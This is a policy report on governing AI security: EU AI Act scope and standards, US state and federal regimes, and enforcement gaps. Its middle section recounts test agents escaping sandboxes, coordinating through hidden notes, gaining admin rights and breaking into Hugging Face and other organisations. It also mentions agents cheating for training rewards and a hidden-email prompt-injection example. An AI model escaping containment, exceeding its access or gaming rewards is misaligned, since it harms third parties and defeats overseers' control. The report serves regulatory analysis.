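# Governance bottlenecks in AI security: where institutions, standards and enforcement fall short

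## What governing AI security involves and how to recognise a bottleneck

AI security means protecting AI models and the systems built on them from theft, tampering and manipulation, and containing AI agents so that they do not attack anyone else's systems. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. Most of this work falls to the companies that build and use AI. Governing it means deciding what those companies must do, writing that down precisely enough to follow, checking whether they do it, and acting when they do not. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that cover part of AI security. The US federal government and the United Kingdom rely mainly on voluntary agreements with developers.

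### What AI security covers

Theft is the simplest case. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An intruder who copies them from a developer's servers can run the model without the developer's safeguards or retrain it for another purpose, and the developer has no way to take the copy back.

An attacker can manipulate an AI system without breaking into it. For example, a company might give its staff an assistant that reads their email, and an outsider might send a message with hidden text telling the assistant to forward recent contracts to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the outsider has succeeded with a prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an AI system reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

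An agent can also carry out an attack. A developer testing an agent's hacking skills on a simulated network might accidentally leave a connection to the real internet open, and later discover that the agent has broken into another company. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that this risk is not just hypothetical. Containment refers to the technical barriers that keep a model away from systems it should not reach.

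AI safety and AI security overlap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of rules for the most advanced models, defines safety as managing the risks that stem from powerful models, and security as cyber and physical measures against malicious use. A chatbot that gives a user dangerous medical advice has a safety problem that involves no attacker. Stolen weights and the hijacked email assistant are plainly security problems. The runaway agent doesn't fit the CSIS definition of security well, because no person acted with malice. This report still treats it as a security problem because the victim suffers an ordinary computer intrusion and the remedies are ordinary security engineering, such as isolating networks and restricting access. The classification matters because a law drafted with human attackers in mind may not cover such an incident.

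The names of official bodies don't reliably separate AI safety from AI security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Laws and frameworks also combine safety and security. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that all nine call for developers to produce a single document covering risks, mitigations and protections. Eight include security measures against unauthorised access, and the exception is a proposal by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

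### Who does the work

The developer is the organisation that trains a model. EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital, uses an AI system in its own work. Standards bodies turn general duties into technical instructions. Regulators supervise companies and can punish them. Evaluators test models or audit companies, sometimes for a regulator and sometimes by private agreement with the developer.

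One institution can hold several of these roles, and one role can be split among many institutions. The EU does both, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, the legal term for models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Enforcing the rules on AI systems falls mostly to national governments. Each member state needs a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate systems already on sale and impose fines. It also needs a notifying authority, which designates the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. AISI and CAISSI, which test models that developers agree to hand over, have no comparable powers.

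A single rule shows how the tasks connect. Suppose a law requires developers to protect model weights from theft. Legislators have to decide which developers it covers and whether it applies to models still being tested. A standards body then translates "protect" into specific controls that engineers can implement, such as who may open the file and how the company logs each access, and asks affected firms and outside experts for comments. The regulator hires people who can judge a security plan, and they or an evaluator check that the controls are actually in place. Developers report break-ins. If a customer's careless set-up let the intruder in, somebody must decide whether the developer or the deployer is responsible. Only then can the regulator order a repair or impose a penalty that will survive a challenge. Some of these tasks can run in parallel, but a late or poor result in one usually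 causes problems in later ones.

### What older security regimes teach

AI security law is too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence on where such chains fail comes from other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), published by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, examines how US regimes get private companies to adopt security standards. It counts seven regimes, covering chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, classified contracts and defence contractors' data. An overview table adds an eighth, FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, and the analysis often draws on it. The research also included 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

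Four elements recur in every regime they examined:

- Leadership and institutional capacity: the legal authority, money, expertise and tools to design the regime and run it.
- Security requirements: the standards that tell companies how to protect systems, data and physical assets, either by prescribing controls or by setting outcomes and leaving the method open.
- Compliance verification: audits, inspections, reporting duties, automated scans and self-certification.
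- Enforcement mechanisms: penalties, withdrawal of licences or contracts, and public disclosure of failures.

Their main finding is that when one or more of these elements is underdeveloped or badly implemented, regimes are less effective at achieving widespread compliance and often have more gaps in the adoption of security measures.

Among the cases behind that finding, the electricity sector had requirements but no authority to enforce them. A 1965 blackout that cut off more than 30 million people led to the creation of NERC, an industry body that issued voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. NERC asked for stronger powers, and Congress made penalties possible in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The chemical-plant regime's statutory authority expired in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce the regime's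 rules. Even before that, its cybersecurity guidance had gone more than a decade without review or update, and some plants considered the guidance irrelevant to them.

Weak verification is harder to see from outside, because compliance looks good when a regime trusts companies' own statements. The US Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and with poor protection of sensitive information. Health regulators also found unexpected failings when they moved from self-assessments to proactive audits. Outside checks can also fail. Independent researchers tested the scanning tools that payment-card companies use to demonstrate compliance and found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious weaknesses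 sometimes received certificates.

Mitch and colleagues found that enforcement authorities seldom use their harshest tools. Authorities usually give companies that fall short a remediation plan with deadlines, and reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. A low number of fines may therefore mean either that companies fix problems under threat of penalties or that nobody is checking for violations.

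The study identifies two principles in addition to the elements. The first, proportionality, means matching requirements to a company's risk and its capacity to comply. FedRAMP, for instance, sorts cloud services into low, moderate and high impact tiers and sets stricter requirements for the higher tiers. Proportionality is hard to get right, and many small firms, particularly those with fewer than 50 employees, describe the rules for classified and defence work as a barrier to entering the market. The second, stakeholder engagement and transparency, means involving the affected parties in designing and running the regime, partly to catch unworkable rules and partly because companies more readily obey rules they helped to shape.

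Interviewees saw both benefits and drawbacks in prescriptive security requirements. A security manager found the prescriptive rules for classified work easy to understand and follow. Others called such rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies come to treat them as boxes to tick. Looser standards avoid these problems but need a reviewer who can judge whether each company's own plan is good enough, which moves the burden from the standards body to the regulator's staff.

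The study has limits as a guide for AI regulators. It measures compliance better than security, because too little public data exists on how well the covered organisations resist attack. Mitch and colleagues say they could not draw firm conclusions about which approach gives the best protection. They looked almost entirely at US regimes, whose features sometimes reflect political compromise more than design. Some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration in early 2025, and the sample includes relatively few current employees of AI developers. The interviews also dealt largely with which controls developers find difficult and where government could help, so the four elements rest mainly on the case studies. The elements make a sound checklist, and the study uses them to build model regimes for AI, but they do not show how much a given improvement would increase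 security.

### Bottlenecks and gaps

A bottleneck is the step in a governance process that limits what the whole process achieves, so improving other steps changes little. For example, a law might cover 40 developers, with enough reviewers to examine 10 developers' security plans a year and a legal team able to pursue 20 cases. Doubling the number of reviewers would allow 20 developers to be examined each year, while doubling the legal team would leave the number at 10.

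Now suppose the standard that reviewers need is two years late. They have nothing to compare the plans with, so output falls to zero, and adding reviewers would not raise it. The shortage of reviewers remains, but it is a gap that is not yet binding, meaning a weakness that would hold the process back if another one were not already doing so. It becomes the bottleneck once the standard is published. If a government waits until then to start recruiting, the recruitment time adds to the delay, so a gap of this sort can deserve attention before it binds.

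Real regimes rarely work so mechanically. If a law covers half of all developers and the regulator checks half of those, it checks a quarter of developers overall. Doubling either share would double the result, so neither weakness is a bottleneck in the strict sense. Elements can also partly substitute for one another. Public disclosure, for example, can put pressure on companies that inspectors never visit. RAND's finding supports the claim that a weak element does damage, but it doesn't show whether that element sets the limit for everything else.

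It takes further evidence to show that a particular step is the bottleneck. One sign is that work piles up before the step while people further along have little to do. Another is that those who need the result find ways around the step, as some federal agencies did by using uncertified services when FedRAMP was slow to authorise new cloud providers. Records of what happened after someone increased the step's capacity are better evidence, but they are scarce. If results barely improved, the bottleneck was elsewhere.

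### Four measures

Elapsed time is the number of days between the event that requires or permits someone to act and the finished result, so it depends on what counts as finished. President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing advanced models on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced it as final on 3 August, 62 days later. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would begin. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the text still unpublished on 10 September, 100 days after the order. The elapsed time is therefore 62 days if the end point is the announcement, but at least 100 days if it is the publication of the text, which outsiders need to judge the tests.

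Backlog is the number of cases waiting at a given date. Dividing it by the number completed each month gives a rough waiting time in months. With 60 security plans in the queue and five reviews a month, a plan that arrives today waits about a year. If more than five new plans arrive each month, the wait keeps growing. Backlogs understate the problem when those waiting give up and leave the queue, as the agencies with uncertified cloud services did.

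The share of cases covered is the number of cases a regime has dealt with divided by the number it should deal with. EU member states had to designate their AI authorities and single points of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, by Marcelin's count, the Commission's public list held contact points for eight of 27 countries, or 30%. That figure counts only countries with a listed contact point. A country may have an authority that the Commission has not yet listed, and a listed authority may have nobody able to examine an AI system.

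The last measure is staff per supervised firm. The US health-records regime covers more than a million organisations and at one point, after a long decline in staff, had only 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. AI regulators will have far better ratios because so few companies train the most advanced models, but these ratios overstate their capacity, since a single large developer could occupy a specialist team for months. Where an agency does not publish staff numbers, its budget is a crude substitute. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News.

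### The regimes in play

The state laws bind the largest developers, but not all of these laws are in force yet. California's has been in force since January 2026, while New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's at the start of the same year, the trade news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The EU's law takes effect in stages. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, following an amendment described by The National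 Law Review in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

US federal policy is harder to characterise. The June order expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permit, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed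 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, and allows that these steps might later become law.

The accord got its first official deadlines on 3 December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Developers have until 31 December to hire their auditors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which would override stronger state laws. They say one bill's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests developers have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. Federal officials can also use powers under other laws. CSIS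 notes that on 12 June the government used an export-control directive to bar non-US citizens from two models, Mythos and Fable.

| Regime | Legal force on developers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models | General-purpose model duties: 2 August 2025. Commission enforcement: 2 August 2026. High-risk system duties: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
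| California SB 53 | Binding state law, signed September 2025; outside audits optional | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding state law, signed December 2025; outside audits optional | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding state law, signed July 2026; outside audits compulsory | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US federal arrangements | Voluntary testing framework and accord; existing powers such as export controls remain binding | Executive order: 2 June 2026. Framework announced as final: 3 August 2026. Accord: 29 September 2026 |
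| UK arrangements | Voluntary; AISI tests models by agreement and cannot compel access | AISI: November 2023, under its earlier name. Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a company pledge: May 2024 |

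## Deciding what the rules cover: testing, internal use and research

If a law's scope leaves out a risky activity, even a well-staffed regulator with good standards has nothing to enforce. The EU faced this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. The AI Act is designed around the moment when a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

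### The breach of Hugging Face

The intrusion grew out of a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the limits of its models' abilities, and relied on isolated virtual computers to keep them off the internet. Agents got past those barriers and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, shortly before announcing the breach, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted at the time.

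The trouble started two months earlier, during training. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) took this detail from a conference talk OpenAI gave in August. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent with a spreadsheet task it could not complete tried to reach the internet through an internal software service. It failed, but left a file there. Agents in other runs began leaving one another notes in the same place. | OpenAI reports no alert at this stage. |
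| 26 May | Agents got online without permission. | Around this date an internal team saw an agent using the notes as a message board and reaching the internet. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the internal service. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked the service offline. | Responders found the compromise, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the routes they knew of. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
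| 8–13 July | Agents got online by a new route. Using publicly exposed credentials and unknown software flaws, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion. |
| 16–17 July | Agents were by now working their way into OpenAI's own network. | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. |
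| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. | An alert about its own network led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and this showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. |

Hugging Face had treated the intruder as an unknown outside adversary and reported it to law enforcement. Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that many experts assumed a foreign government was probing defences. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July, stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, and published its technical report on 26 August.

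People at OpenAI saw part of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, before any agent entered Hugging Face's servers. Two groups knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it or understand its significance. They fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests. Fifty-five days passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably behind the breach. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This chronology comes largely from OpenAI, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings and two outside evaluators reviewed the models' behaviour.

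Anthropic's incidents were simpler because its models had no barrier to defeat. On 30 July it disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). The models' task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which also covers a fourth case, explains that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the real internet. Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins during their own tests.

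### The research exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or that put AI systems into service there. Article 2(8), reproduced by activeMind.legal, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before either event. Exempt activities must still comply with other EU law, and the Act still covers "testing in real world conditions".

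Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, argues that the exemption covers the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes him as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". This reading depends on the words "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Nobody had supplied the internal model to a customer, so on this reading the duties that come with supply had not begun. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

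Other parts of the Act support Scannell. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, applies only once a model is on the market. The European Commission's web page *Scope and objectives* also weighs against wider coverage, stating that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

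The opposing argument is based on the developer's conduct as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling advanced models, so they had to assess what those models might do, including whether humans might lose control of them. On this view, the violation is a poor risk assessment by a company bound by the Act, and the breach during the test is evidence of it. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, until the model is retired.

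The code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its key phrase here is "along the entire model lifecycle". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, points out that the code expressly includes development before a model reaches the market. Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

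This argument fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released. It is harder to apply to the internal model, because lifecycle duties apply only to models that the Act covers. Pistillo separates the question of when duties apply from the question of which models are covered. Duties can apply to a covered model before its release, but that does not establish that the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

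One possible answer is to treat related models as a single model. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission counts everything that follows a large pre-training run as part of the same lifecycle. If an internal model and a product share a pre-training run, testing the internal model could count as part of the product's lifecycle. The argument would need the sort of relationship OpenAI describes between its next product, Astra, and another internal model, which took part in the activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI says the two belonged to the same family but had different later training. It describes the model that led the Hugging Face intrusion as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish a common origin.

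Internal use might also be covered as a kind of market placement. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might qualify, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's text gives this reading some support. It defines putting an AI system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, adds that a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts AI they use only in-house.

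But Recital 97 also says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to serving outsiders and do not affect people's rights. The words "in the Union" also make it harder to cover a model used only by staff in the United States. Even Pistillo, who favours covering internal deployment, places the research and testing that precede it outside the Act. A model that the developer's engineers in Europe already use to write code is therefore easier to cover than one still being tested for hacking ability.

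The separate exemption for science does not help developers much either. Article 2(6) excludes models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads "sole purpose" narrowly and contrasts science with research aimed at products, which the Act's recitals treat separately. A model trained only to study how neural networks work might qualify, but one that helps a company build better models for sale probably would not. The line between scientific and product research is blurred, though, according to the memorandum, because a general scientific finding can end up in the next product.

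In October a Commission official described another approach, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny relays. The Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping a laboratory. The result seems sensible, but it has the weakest basis in the Act's text, because "placing on the market" and "putting into service" both describe supply by a company, and nobody chose to supply these agents.

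The closest textual support is the rule that real-world testing stays covered. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary exercise outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, which makes it a planned trial rather than an accident. The Act does not define real-world conditions in general terms, according to the article, so a regulator has some room to argue that a test running against another company's live servers qualifies.

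The official's position also fits badly with what the Commission said in September. If the duty to assess risk begins with pre-training, a regulator should be able to ask about containment before anything escapes. But a regulator that can't enforce the rules until an escape affects the EU can't order better barriers in advance, although the threat of punishment may encourage them.

Risk assessment is the better argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the exemption is a serious defence for the internal model, which caused more of the damage. Politicians and campaigners who want the incidents covered disagree about whether the Act's existing text is good enough. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty" and that a broad exemption would mean the Act needed updating. Risto Uuk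 of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, says nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal cases as early as December, so it may soon have to defend one of these readings.

### Unreleased models under state law

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Pistillo quotes the clause that requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their most advanced models, so the law applies without anyone having to argue that internal use amounts to a sale. California also counts the computing power used to retrain a model when determining whether the law applies, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis of unreleased models.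 A model can therefore come under the law while its developer is still improving it.

The requirement is limited to "catastrophic" risks. Having four code repositories copied and a set of credentials stolen is serious for Hugging Face, but far from catastrophic. A developer could therefore manage its catastrophic risks competently and still let an agent attack another company.

Illinois goes further in its wording because its law, Huxiu reports, names development among the activities that bring a company within its scope. But the main disclosure duties in the state laws still apply to deployment, so the laws control training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and, in Illinois, annual outside audits. An auditor might find that a developer has poor procedures for handling alerts, but would be unlikely to stop a particular test on 27 June.

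New York's law, modelled largely on California's, also relies on a safety framework that large developers must write and publish. How firmly it governs an unreleased model will depend a good deal on what the developer writes in that framework about testing and internal use, and on whether the state can enforce it. Bailey wrote in July that the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered a reporting duty in any of the three states, though only California's law was in force at the time.

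### Release or training as the starting point

It makes sense to start regulating at release because a release is public and dated, and a regulator can compare the product with the developer's documents. European product law already works this way, which is why Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the AI Act to Soares as "product legislation". Training and testing, by contrast, happen in private, and no regulator could follow every run at every developer. Anthropic had to search more than 141,000 runs to find three incidents.

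Testing is also part of security work. Before a developer decides which safeguards to put on the version customers use, it needs to know how well the model can hack, and it can't find out with all the safeguards on. If each such test needed heavy paperwork or permission, some developers would test less and release models they understood poorly. Rules designed for a handful of large companies would also burden universities and small laboratories. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that Europe should discourage irresponsible conduct through clearer rules and dissuasive fines rather than ban research.

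The argument for starting the rules at training is that the danger exists as soon as a model can act, whoever is allowed to use it. Developers' internal models are often more capable than their products, and GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, as Pistillo notes. Test models may also run with fewer safeguards. If a developer has not protected an unreleased model's weights, a thief can copy them as easily as a product's. A law that begins at release leaves the period before release uncovered and gives developers a reason to keep their strongest models in-house.

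Training can also create behaviour that later causes trouble. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards for cheating in training, including by exploiting flaws in the systems around them. It says this may have made the internal model more likely to use similar techniques in the hacking tests. A regulator that first sees such a model at release can ask for safeguards, but it is too late to ask why nobody corrected the training.

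Lawmakers can apply rules from the training stage without requiring a regulator to approve every experiment. They can set a threshold, such as the start of a large pre-training run or an amount of computing power, and exempt smaller projects. Above the threshold, the law could require a written containment plan, a named person with authority to stop a run, and records that an inspector can examine later. Such requirements would have been directly relevant on 27 June, when on-call staff had to judge whether an alert justified stopping the test.

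Rules could also attach duties to dangerous activities, whatever stage the model has reached. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could require, and suggested restricting internet access until a developer has dealt with safety problems. Defining the activity correctly is difficult. A duty limited to hacking tests would have covered ExploitGym but missed the first escape attempt, which began with a spreadsheet. Extending the duty to every agent that runs code on a networked computer would have covered both, but also a lot of ordinary software research.

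## Turning legal duties into technical standards

Once a law covers an activity, engineers need to know what to build and inspectors what to look for. An inspector can check a security requirement only if it specifies what it applies to, what it requires, how to test for it and what result counts as a pass.

A legal duty to protect model weights could become a technical standard that requires a company to encrypt every stored copy of the weights, including backups. To test compliance, an inspector could pick 20 copies from the company's register, search its storage for unlisted copies, and try to read every file without the key. The company would pass if the inspector found no unlisted copies and couldn't read any of the files.

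If a legal duty to encrypt data doesn't define which systems it covers, a company may encrypt its main servers and forget the backups. Without a common test method, two inspectors can reach opposite verdicts on the same storage system. Without a pass mark, an inspector who finds three readable files out of 20 may be unable to say whether that breaks the law.

A rule can have all four parts and still do little for security. If a developer must assess the risk of theft once a year, an inspector can check the date on the assessment in a minute but learns nothing about whether the protections work. Procedural rules like this can apply to every company and go out of date slowly, which makes them tempting when experts can't agree on a technical test.

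CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work on AI through a joint committee, are mainly responsible for writing standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods for assessing compliance.

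### The duty for high-risk systems

High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a loan or a university place, and those built into products such as medical devices. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires them to have an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names the attacks that providers must address where appropriate:

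- data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its data
- "model flaws", which the Act does not define.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act outlines a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems but doesn't say how to measure cybersecurity or what level is enough. Article 13 still requires providers to state, in a system's instructions for use, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested it.

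The word "appropriate" is vague for a good reason. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that nobody can expect a complex model to resist every attack, because developers can't foresee all of them and attackers adapt to each new defence. A provider has to consider what the system is for and what current technology can do, then reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Two honest providers of similar systems could settle on quite different levels.

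Nolte and colleagues also point out that the AI Act treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity problem and accidental errors as a robustness problem, whereas the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both. This split makes it harder to apply the Act to agent containment, because Article 15 protects an AI system from outsiders rather than outsiders from the system. A regulator could perhaps treat an escape as a robustness failure, since high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults, but the agents in the 2026 break-ins were not high-risk products.

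It is also difficult to decide which weaknesses are specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that an ordinary program with fixed rules replaces the model, then checking whether the weakness disappears. Hidden text in an email does nothing to a fixed-rule mail sorter, so prompt injection is specific to AI. A stolen administrator password works equally well against both systems. This distinction matters because the European draft standard leaves weaknesses that aren't specific to AI to other standards.

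### The draft European standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is meant to set out in technical detail what Article 15's cybersecurity duty requires. The joint committee submitted it for comment in May 2026. The German consultation ran until 15 July, according to the catalogue entry from DIN, the national standards institute (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). A standards catalogue lists the publication date as 12 January 2027.

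The draft is strongest on what must be protected. A binding annex lists the AI-specific assets, and the definitions settle several points that the Act leaves open. They distinguish direct prompt injection, where the attacker types instructions into the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in a document or web page that the system reads later. Model theft includes both taking the model file and copying the model by sending it many questions and recording the answers. A model flaw is a weakness in design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. Nolte and colleagues had found no established technical meaning for "model flaw".

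For each of the five kinds of attack listed in the Act, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the attack, and to control its consequences. A separate clause covers threats to generative models, which produce text or images.

The testing chapter covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It also covers when in a system's life to test and how much to assume the attacker knows. Standardising these choices is useful because an attacker who has the model's weights can search for weaknesses far more efficiently than one who can only send questions.

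The acceptance criteria are the weak part. The scope statement offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but the clause on acceptance criteria fills less than one page of a document with more than 50. That is too short to give a numerical threshold for each attack on each kind of system, so providers will probably have to set many thresholds themselves.

Providers can also use alternative measures when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if they justify those measures in the technical documentation. Some flexibility of this kind is unavoidable because the field changes so quickly, but it leaves more for the regulator's reviewers to decide.

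The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers and networks an AI system runs on. Copying a model's weights with a stolen password counts as model theft under the draft's definition, but the controls that would prevent it largely belong to other standards. The draft also focuses on high-risk systems. Its principles can be applied more widely, but developers of general-purpose models are not obliged to follow it.

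### Presumption of conformity

Companies can sell their products without following European standards, and they follow them mainly for the legal benefit. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. CEN and CENELEC first publish the standard. The Commission then reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

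According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a regulator questions the security of a bank's credit-scoring system. If the provider followed a cited cybersecurity standard, it can produce its test records, and the regulator must show that the system still falls short. If no such standard exists, the provider must show why the measures it chose were "appropriate", and it may not know whether the regulator or a court agrees until the dispute ends.

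One standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has been published and cited by the Commission. It came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published in support of the Act. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard helps a provider organise its work and keep its records in order, but it does not cover Article 15's cybersecurity duty. Until the Commission cites prEN 18282 or a similar standard, no harmonised AI standard gives a presumption of conformity with that duty.

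Without a finished standard, a provider must itself list the plausible attacks, choose defences, decide how to test them and what result is good enough, and write down its reasons. It can borrow from the draft standard, but doing so brings no legal benefit. Certificates under existing international standards may not help much either. The Commission notes that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, don't match those of the quality management system the Act requires.

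Two other routes can replace a harmonised standard. Nolte and colleagues note that a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts as proof of compliance, but only for the requirements it covers. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the EU AI Act if suitable standards are missing. It would then not have to wait for the standards bodies to agree, but it would still have to find test methods and pass marks that the experts have not yet settled.

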